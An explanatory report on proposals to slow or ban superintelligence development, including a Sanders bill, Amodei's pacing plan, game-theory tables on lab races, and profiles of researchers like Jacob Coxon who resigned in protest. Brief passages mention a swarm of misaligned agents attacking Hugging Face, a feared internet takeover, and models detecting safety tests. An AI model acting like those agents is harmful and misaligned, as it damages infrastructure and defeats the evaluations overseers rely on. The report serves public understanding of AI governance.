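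Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that refuses to join a treaty. This follows from his belief that a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 10% has to weigh it against the chance of starting a war, and may well prefer a treaty with weaker enforcement.

### The Sanders bill

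Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune those systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. A ban on modifying models could make it harder to improve their safety, unless the rules allowed exceptions.

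The permanent part depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors defined superintelligence at the unveiling as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI and arguably some current models. Both versions would cover a system that was dangerously good at hacking and persuasion but poor at much else. But regulators would have to recognise such a system before it did damage, using tests that models can often detect.

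The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Unlike the Statement, the published summaries of the bill give no condition for lifting the ban. A developer who found a reliable way to control such a system would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

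Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress should be friendlier. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democrats in the incoming Senate and at least 259 in the House. But a bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Wiblin points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat behind them, Sanders and Casar would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

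A veto looks likely. Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and The Standard notes that one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports, have a better chance and might win enough Republican votes to survive a veto.

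### Pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the Sanders bill. Lab employees have made a related request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

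His plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training and safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep advanced chips out of China in the meantime. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did.

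Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Musk, however, thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold what they had developed from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models from the public would not stop labs from using them internally to build their successors.

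The Trump administration was much less keen. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". His adviser David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", saying they already led the field and didn't need anybody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he also accused them of trying to form a cartel. But on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary version of some of these ideas that has no legal force.

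Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would also examine the model. A hostile commentary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), notes that officials could block training and internal use as well as public release. The law would also require embedded evaluators. The last two principles concern speed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a powerful new model to develop the next one, and safety thresholds that labs would have to meet before advancing.

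Anthropic has already acted on some of this. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators' access falls short of what employees get, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

| Demand | What would stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
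| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 pause letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Labs, or governments if labs refused | At least six months |
| 2025 Statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and research into better algorithms | A coalition led by the US and China | Evidence that development can continue safely |
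| Sanders bill | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI temporarily | A new federal department | For the pause, a staffed department with rules in place |
| Pacing | Individual steps that haven't passed safety checks | Evaluators and companies now, governments later | Passing the checks |
| Shutdown by one company | All of that company's frontier development | The company itself | Nothing, unless it reopened |

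### Why some campaigners want more than pacing

With pacing, labs would keep developing more powerful AI and use checks along the way to decide when to slow down, whereas a prohibition would stop them from going further until they had shown that superintelligence was safe. Amodei plainly expects labs to meet his safety thresholds, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If the thresholds were so strict that no lab could meet them, pacing could have the same effect as a prohibition.

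Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think approving models one at a time is bound to fail, according to Common Dreams. Nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do later, so official approval could make a dangerous project look respectable. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, since regulators have to decide even when the tests are poor. It is also a problem for the Statement, because scientists would eventually need evidence to reach agreement.

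Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, considers the proposed waiting period too short. Suppose a lab produces a new generation of models every four months. Adding a full 90 days would stretch that to about seven months, so the lab would produce fewer than two generations a year instead of three. The real delay would probably be smaller, because older models could keep working on the successor during the wait. That is still a meaningful slowdown, but if each generation speeds up work on the next one enough, the gains could cancel out the delay.

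Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it has supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law, and getting his principles passed will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic's lobbying over the next year should show whether Bullock is right.

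Casar responded to the second essay by repeating that dangerous AI needs a ban. The best argument for pacing is that a modest law could pass while a ban fails. That argument doesn't settle whether Amodei would want a ban if he could get one. Zvi asks him whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. If he wouldn't, China and competition aren't his main reasons for continuing, and he owes the public a fuller explanation of why he thinks Anthropic can build such a system safely.

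### If one company stops

People at the labs often say that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build superintelligence anyway. This argument combines a claim about when superintelligence would be built with a claim that others would build it less carefully.

The claim about timing is fairly strong when only one company stops. The leading labs' newest models were close in capability in November, so another lab would probably soon build what the first had been working toward. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, are also close behind, by about four months according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). If that estimate is right, others might match today's best models within a few months even if all the leading labs halted.

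Rival labs might take longer to build superintelligence without a leader to follow. They copy the leaders' methods, train on their models' output and raise money by promising to catch up. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured how much rivals would slow down if Anthropic dropped out, but it would be surprising if they didn't slow down at all.

Companies also have more room to slow down than they claim. Anthropic's six-week delay didn't depend on anyone else waiting, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without losing its place at the frontier. These are much smaller sacrifices than stopping, but they refute the strongest version of the objection, that any delay is useless or ruinous.

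The claim about who would do it worse depends on what the careful company does with its position. If it uses its lead to test a dangerous model for longer, its presence may help. If it releases models as quickly as everyone else, it mostly adds another competitor. (An individual engineer who expects her employer to replace her faces a similar question on a smaller scale.)

Two simple games show how the incentives work. In each, two labs must decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each pair is Lab A's payoff, and higher numbers mean outcomes a lab prefers. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs might look like this:

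| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for Lab A either way, and the same goes for Lab B. So both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused.

In a stag hunt, winning the race is worth less than pausing together.

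| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now Lab A wants to pause if Lab B does, and to race if Lab B races. Let p be the chance that Lab B pauses. Pausing gives Lab A an average of 4p, while racing gives it 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Pausing is better when

4p > 1 + 2p,

which means p > 1/2. With a 60% chance that Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 2.4 by pausing and 2.2 by racing. With a 40% chance, it gets 1.6 by pausing and 1.8 by racing. Two labs that would both prefer to pause can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other.

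### Which game the labs are in

The answer depends mostly on what a lab thinks it would gain by winning. A lab that expects to control its superintelligence sees an enormous payoff from racing alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects to lose control sees much less reason to get there first. If racing alone were worth only 1 in the second table, Lab A should pause once it thought there was a 25% chance that Lab B would pause.

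The leaders of different labs may disagree about which game they are in. If Lab A's leaders think it's a stag hunt but Lab B's leaders think it's a prisoner's dilemma, Lab B will race, and Lab A, knowing this, will race too. One sufficiently confident competitor can therefore undo a pause that everyone else wants.

Having more labs makes trust harder. Suppose a pause works only if five rivals all pause, and each decides independently. If each is 80% likely to pause, the chance that all five do is only about 33%. For that chance to exceed one half, each must be more than 87% likely to pause. Real labs watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a public commitment by one could lead the others to pause too.

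There's some evidence of this. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day, as a lab in a stag hunt would. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow suggests he expects everyone to race. No lab has yet had to respond to a rival's offer to stop training, which would be the real test.

Both tables also rest on assumptions that some people at the labs would reject. One is that both labs pausing is better than both racing. Amodei doesn't believe this about a full halt, because he thinks AI's benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He may see slower progress as a stag hunt and still not want a halt on any terms. Another assumption is that pausing alone is the worst outcome, scored 0. A company that thinks each extra racer makes disaster more likely might score it 2, and would then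 do better in the stag hunt by pausing, whatever its rival did.

### Verification, antitrust and China

In a stag hunt, good verification could be nearly enough, because labs would rather pause together and mainly need to know that the others are pausing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that knows its rival has paused still prefers to race, so somebody has to punish racing. With a penalty of 2, racing alone would be worth 2, less than the 3 from pausing together, and racing together would be worth −1. Inspectors would have to catch a racing lab more than half the time for this penalty to work. The Sanders bill combines inspection with severe penalties, while Amodei's commitment to evaluators provides only inspection.

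Large training runs are fairly easy to spot because they need huge data centres. New algorithms are harder to detect, as are thousands of agents doing research on chips that also serve customers. OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, according to Zvi's newsletter. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling number means pretraining is producing better models. Tracking it could help outsiders follow this part of progress, but it would miss much of what labs gain from reinforcement learning, and someone would have to check that companies reported it honestly.

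Antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors differently from a decision one of them makes alone. Sacks is right that Anthropic can delay a model by six weeks without consulting anyone. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a joint delay, regulators or private plaintiffs could call it a conspiracy to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* adds that American officials withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by this summer.

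Even a public offer to stop if others did might carry legal risk. In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission accused the truck-rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor to collude, partly because of what its chairman had said on a call with investors. That case was about raising prices, and a court might treat a safety pause more leniently. Still, a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against making the offer.

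Amodei has asked for a limited antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear it would strengthen the biggest firms. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly objects that regulation favors established companies, which can afford compliance costs that would put a new company out of business. These are good reasons to be suspicious of a private deal between the leading companies. A law with a high computing threshold would avoid some of the problem, because it would exempt small developers and companies wouldn't have to negotiate with one another to comply. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still face the full cost of compliance.

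No American law or waiver can bind Chinese developers. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not reach superintelligence first. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei also supports export controls, which may give American labs time to slow down but make it harder to convince Chinese officials that his proposal is about safety.

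Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him praising Ronald Reagan for negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev. Despite decades of hostility between their countries, the two leaders signed a treaty in 1987 that let each side inspect the other's missile sites. Algorithms are harder to count than missiles, but data centres are big enough to inspect. The United States and China have also been setting up a hotline for AI incidents since September.

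The argument for racing China also depends on the assumption that the winner would control what it built. If nobody can control superintelligence, an American one would be about as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and the Chinese government has the same reason to fear its own. That makes an agreement more plausible than it looks from the rhetoric, but only if both governments come to believe in the danger.

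### Shutting down to send a message

Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have proposed that one frontier company close without waiting for any of this. The company would announce that its product could end the human race, that it didn't know how to make the technology safe, and that it refused to be responsible for the result.

The race objection treats rivals' plans as fixed, but the proposal holds that a shutdown could influence them. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be giving up all its future profits, which politicians might take much more seriously than another essay. Other companies say they would like to slow down but can't trust their competitors, and seeing a competitor stop could change their minds. In the stag hunt above, a lab that thought its rival had a 40% chance of pausing would race, but it would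 pause if a shutdown raised its estimate to 60%.

People who favour a shutdown admit that it probably wouldn't produce sensible regulation or a coordinated slowdown by itself, but they think it would still be better than racing with some safety research on the side.

One reply is that a closed company can't do safety research. The defenders answer that the labs' research isn't reducing the risk much, and that the company could instead spend everything it has left on safety and coordination. Its researchers could study existing models and negotiate access to rivals' newer ones. That looks better than closing outright, because it would keep most of the dramatic effect and the company could still contribute something. But its access to new models would depend on its rivals' goodwill, and its money would eventually run out.

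Another reply is that the public might not believe the explanation. If a struggling lab closed, people would assume it had run out of money and was claiming a nobler reason. They would probably believe OpenAI or Anthropic, because investors value those companies so highly, but for the same reason their shareholders would fight hardest to stop a closure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some legal room to put its mission ahead of profit, but directors who tried to close it would still face lawsuits and attempts to replace them.

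Staff might not support a shutdown either. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The board hadn't tried to close the company, but the episode showed how quickly a lab's staff could leave for another company. If most of a closing lab's researchers joined its competitors, the shutdown could speed up their work. A shutdown would be much more effective if many of the researchers refused to build frontier models anywhere.

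A company that isn't ready to close could still say what would make it do so. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi can't find an explanation of how the company would discover this. Anthropic could publish the test results or incidents that would trigger a halt and let the embedded evaluators decide whether they had occurred. Rivals and governments could then respond to specific conditions rather than a promise, and Anthropic would have to defend any decision to carry on after a trigger had occurred.

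## Who has resigned in protest, and what they said

Some people have left frontier labs over the danger of superintelligence and told the public why. News outlets tend to list them together. Nikitas's HuffPost Greece article *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (2026) grouped Jacob Coxon with nine other scientists who had resigned and warned about AI. Seven months earlier, CNN (2026) had described a "wave" of researchers and executives who raised the alarm as they left. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covered the same week as CNN and added two xAI co-founders who had quit within a day of each other.

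These lists mix very different cases. A round-up by the radio station KFGO mentioned three alarmed employees at OpenAI, only one of whom had resigned. OpenAI fired another, a safety executive who had opposed AI erotica in ChatGPT, and she disputed its reasons. The third, an engineer, had posted about feeling an existential threat from AI.

### A test

A resignation counts as a protest against building superintelligence if the person left because they objected to building it at all, and said so publicly.

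The last condition is the hardest to apply. One test is whether the employer could have met the objection by running the same project better. Suppose an engineer quits because her lab cut its safety testing from six weeks to one. The lab could win her back by restoring the six weeks, so she objects to how it builds AI and doesn't meet the condition. Her colleague quits because he thinks nobody should train the next model until people know how to control it. He meets the condition because he would object even at the most careful lab.

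Only resignations that pass this test are evidence that insiders think nobody should be building superintelligence now. The test doesn't measure courage or good sense, and someone who leaves over mass surveillance may have a better case than someone who leaves over superintelligence.

The test will also miss researchers who leave over this objection but tell only their managers, and outsiders have no way to count them.

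### Jacob Coxon

Coxon is the clearest case so far. He is a 27-year-old mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of the company's most widely used models, and a co-author of research into how neural networks work internally. Most of the others who have left with public warnings worked on safety or policy, while Coxon worked on making models more capable.

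In May 2026, he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but came to believe that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together.

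Coxon made up his mind to resign after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. He described it to New York Magazine, which published interviews with eight former lab employees on 5 October. According to his account, as relayed in a Chinese commentary on the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), some of the people in the conversation no longer expected governments to regulate in time, let alone cooperate internationally. Coxon had assumed that society as a whole would start treating superintelligence as a serious problem as it came close, but he was hearing a plan for a company to go ahead without that.

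He was also frightened of the models he would be helping to train. Researchers still had to give AI systems ideas and direction, but he thought the next generation of systems, or the one after, might come up with equally good ideas on its own.

A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer, according to The Free Press Journal, but his "feeling of impending doom" remained. That was too little time to find out whether safety work would have helped, but he already objected to the whole project, and a different job within it couldn't have changed that.

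### The statement of 8 September

Coxon at first planned to leave without speaking out, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He changed his mind, and on Tuesday 8 September he announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he was leaving the industry. The posts that followed made six points.

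**AI will soon be extremely powerful.** Coxon expected superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight, and gain real power and resources. Sceptics of rapid self-improvement would dispute "overnight" most. But he told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level, though they could do a lot of damage to infrastructure.

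Coxon wrote that the people building AI are sincerely afraid and believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, but outsiders can't check the private conversations. Two of his former colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed the claim that developers think extinction is possible, which doesn't mean that developers expect it. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next ten years, while Coxon's deadline was the end of 2030 at the latest.

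Gizmodo notes that Coxon acknowledged the fear was not a secret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that the typical respondent to a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the survey asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

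Coxon said that people who build something they think could kill them carry on because of the race. He gave a different explanation for each company.

He said that people at Anthropic call the next year or two the "endgame" or "crunch time". He wrote that accepting the race and entering the endgame was a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its workplace chat software. In his view, a lab should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists before it tries to solve alignment at top speed.

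Coxon said he was optimistic about coordination because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American labs to agree to slow down. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought doing so might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

The people whose plans had alarmed Coxon apparently shared much of his view of the danger, but thought help from governments would come too late. If so, a careful company might have some reason to keep going. Coxon disagreed, and if he was right, a company that plans for coordination to fail makes failure more likely, because its rivals can see that it is still racing.

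**Researchers should think about what they are doing.** The last post was addressed to people who still worked at the labs.

### How he compared the two companies

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff had, according to Coxon, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build superintelligence themselves, despite the risk.

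Jeff Wu, whom New York Magazine also interviewed, gave a similar account. He spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on keeping AI systems obedient to people even when the systems are more intelligent. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and has since left. According to 不懂经, Wu said OpenAI stressed AI's enormous benefits and somewhat played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks but needed to portray OpenAI and China as the irresponsible ones. Each approach gave the company a reason to build faster.

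Wu and Coxon had each left both companies, so neither is a neutral witness. Some people at OpenAI do take the danger very seriously. The Free Press Journal mentions Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents there and put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Coxon said "many" rather than "all", so Williams doesn't refute him, but it's hard to say how typical either man's colleagues are.

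Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly also seems to conflict with his statement the next day, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought that Anthropic was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped it justify pressing on.

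The two remarks are consistent if he thought it was irresponsible to be in the race at all. A company can follow all its safety procedures and still be building something it can't adequately control. He also passes the test for this reason, since he didn't accuse Anthropic of a lapse it could have fixed by itself. Like the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, he objected to building superintelligence under present conditions and didn't claim that nobody could ever build it safely.

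### What he asked of his colleagues

In his statement, Coxon urged lab researchers to consider what the next few years would feel like, and whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He offered them a choice between putting their heads down because "it's happening anyway" and taking "this moment to call for different conditions", as quoted in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He did not ask them to resign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) likewise describes an appeal to staff to rethink their work. Coxon's interview with Axios was about his own reasons for leaving.

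Other people do ask lab staff to leave. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* is subtitled "Please quit". In the discussion around it, one participant instead proposed a strike to demand that labs drop capabilities research in favour of alignment. Somebody replied that strikers would lose their jobs at present, but that a strike might accomplish something in a year or two. A strike would be a way to call for different conditions, though Coxon didn't propose one in his posts.

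He didn't specify the conditions either. Judging by his other points, they would include a slowdown agreed between labs and a much better understanding of a system before anyone trains it further. Employees can ask for both without resigning. Nolan reports that as of July, more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. A researcher might therefore have answered Coxon's appeal by signing a letter, refusing a task or joining a campaign while keeping their job.

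Fortune (2026) criticised his message for not telling people what to do. That is fair with regard to the general public. He made a definite proposal, a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, but he mentioned it in half a sentence and didn't say who should impose it or what ordinary people could do to bring it about.

### Other well-known departures

| Who and when | Role | Stated reason | Demand | Next job |
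| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Neural network researcher at Google | To speak more freely about AI's harms | No further scaling until developers know whether they can control the results | None; he was 75 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher at OpenAI | Lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly | Protection for employees who warn the public | Founded the AI Futures Project |
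| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team | Safety had lost out to products | OpenAI should put safety first | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic | A world in peril, and values that didn't always guide actions | None specific | Writing poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Don't build a business on manipulating users | None reported |
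| Alex Turner, July 2026 | Alignment researcher at Google DeepMind | A Pentagon contract | Binding limits on weapons and surveillance | None reported |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic, briefly in safety | The race to superintelligence | A coordinated slowdown, perhaps a temporary ban | None; he left the industry |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Head of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | Too little care between launches | Safeguards like those of nuclear plants | None reported |

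Hinton's demand is very close to Coxon's, but his resignation wasn't much of a protest against Google. He quit to speak more freely about AI's potential harms, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, and he said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. He was also at an age when many people retire.

Among the earlier cases, Kokotajlo's is the closest to Coxon's. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to study the likely course of AI progress. The New York Post (2024) reported his statement that he had lost hope the company would act responsibly, particularly as it pursued AGI. He said that moving fast and breaking things was the opposite of what such a powerful and poorly understood technology needed. The Post also reported his estimate of a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity. He clearly objected to how OpenAI was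 building AGI, but it is less clear from his statement whether he thought any company could build it responsibly, so he is a borderline case.

When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Within weeks he had joined Anthropic, which was building the same kind of system. His move suggests he wanted a more careful company to do the work, rather than for everyone to stop.

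Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023, where his work included studying why chatbots flatter people and building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). His resignation letter is hard to interpret. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes his warning that the world was in peril and his remark that it was difficult to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions. Entrepreneur says he gave no specific reason for leaving, while Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that he left in part to write poetry. He may well have objected to building superintelligence, but he didn't say so clearly enough for his resignation to count as a public protest against it.

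Hitzig's reasons were much more specific. In an essay for the New York Times, she objected to OpenAI's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and careers, and she argued that an advertising business built on those conversations would give OpenAI a reason to influence users in ways nobody yet understood. She also thought the company might already be eroding its principles to keep people using the product. She resigned in protest in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI could have met her objection by dropping the advertisements and continuing to pursue superintelligence. Her worry would apply equally to a chatbot that never became more capable.

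### Turner and Robinson

Turner's later statements make it easy to misclassify his resignation, which he announced in July after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. He objected that the contract had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and wrote that he couldn't stay "in good conscience". Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner says these commitments aren't binding.

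He tried to change the company before leaving it. According to NDTV, he got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal. In Albert Hirschman's terms, he used voice first and turned to exit when voice failed. His resignation was also harder to dismiss because he could point to a specific proposal that the company hadn't accepted.

In later interviews, Turner has sounded a lot like Coxon. He told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own, but he doubted this would be enough and asked how long it would take for another company to appear that saw no need to slow down. He wants the United States to coordinate its own labs and then reach an agreement with China. It is reasonable to count him among the critics of building superintelligence, but when he resigned, he gave a military contract as his reason.

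Robinson resigned in October after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led work on its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier model releases, according to 不懂经. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic explaining why he left. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it was failing to take the care he thought necessary. He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that a single human mistake couldn't lead to disaster.

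OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson thinks other industries already know how to operate with the care he asks for, and he wants AI companies to learn from them. This suggests he expects the companies to keep operating, so he isn't a borderline case, even though his standard is demanding. A lab that had to understand its models as well as nuclear engineers understand the physics of a reactor might have to stop for years, because nobody understands a frontier model nearly that well.

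### How many there have been

Of these eight, only Coxon clearly passes the test, and Kokotajlo might. *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, cites the Wall Street Journal as saying that Coxon was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI, and that several others had left OpenAI and other companies for the same reason. That suggests the total is small, though probably more than two.

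Much larger figures circulate online. Daily AI Bites' *59 TOP AI RESEARCHERS JUST QUIT IN DISGUST* says that 59 senior researchers left major labs over 18 months, and that none of them were laid off or left for better pay. None of the resignation statements or news reports about the cases above supports that number. Checking it would require all 59 names and each person's stated reason for leaving.

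Even an accurate count of departures would be weak evidence of protest by itself. Fifty-nine resignations over 18 months could easily be ordinary turnover, because the labs together employ thousands of people and rivals in the industry constantly recruit from one another.

### What changed their minds

The eight people New York Magazine interviewed had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and they left in different years. Some feared losing control of the technology, and others objected to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned about jobs. She thought debates about safety focused either on human extinction or on present harms such as bias, and neglected the economic upheaval in between.

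不懂经 points out that most of them had known about the dangers of AI for years, and that some had joined a lab because of those dangers. They resigned after losing trust in the companies and the people running them.

Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from within and failed. He said its leaders were very good at listening to everyone's concerns and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. Coxon noticed something similar at Anthropic, where employees wrote essays and debated the company's direction at length. He said that if everybody was polite enough, you could tell a colleague he was about to lead the world to destruction, have a pleasant conversation about it and hang up. An open argument might have forced somebody to make a decision.

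Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024. He later founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, because he didn't think the companies should audit themselves. He wants outsiders to check how a lab tests its models and makes decisions, which would matter to the public even if everyone at the lab were trustworthy.

Interviews with people who left can't show how common their experience was. Many of their colleagues must have heard the same plans and decided to stay. Hubinger shares Coxon's fears about superintelligence but didn't resign. The two may differ less in how dangerous they think AI is than in how far they trust Anthropic to handle it.

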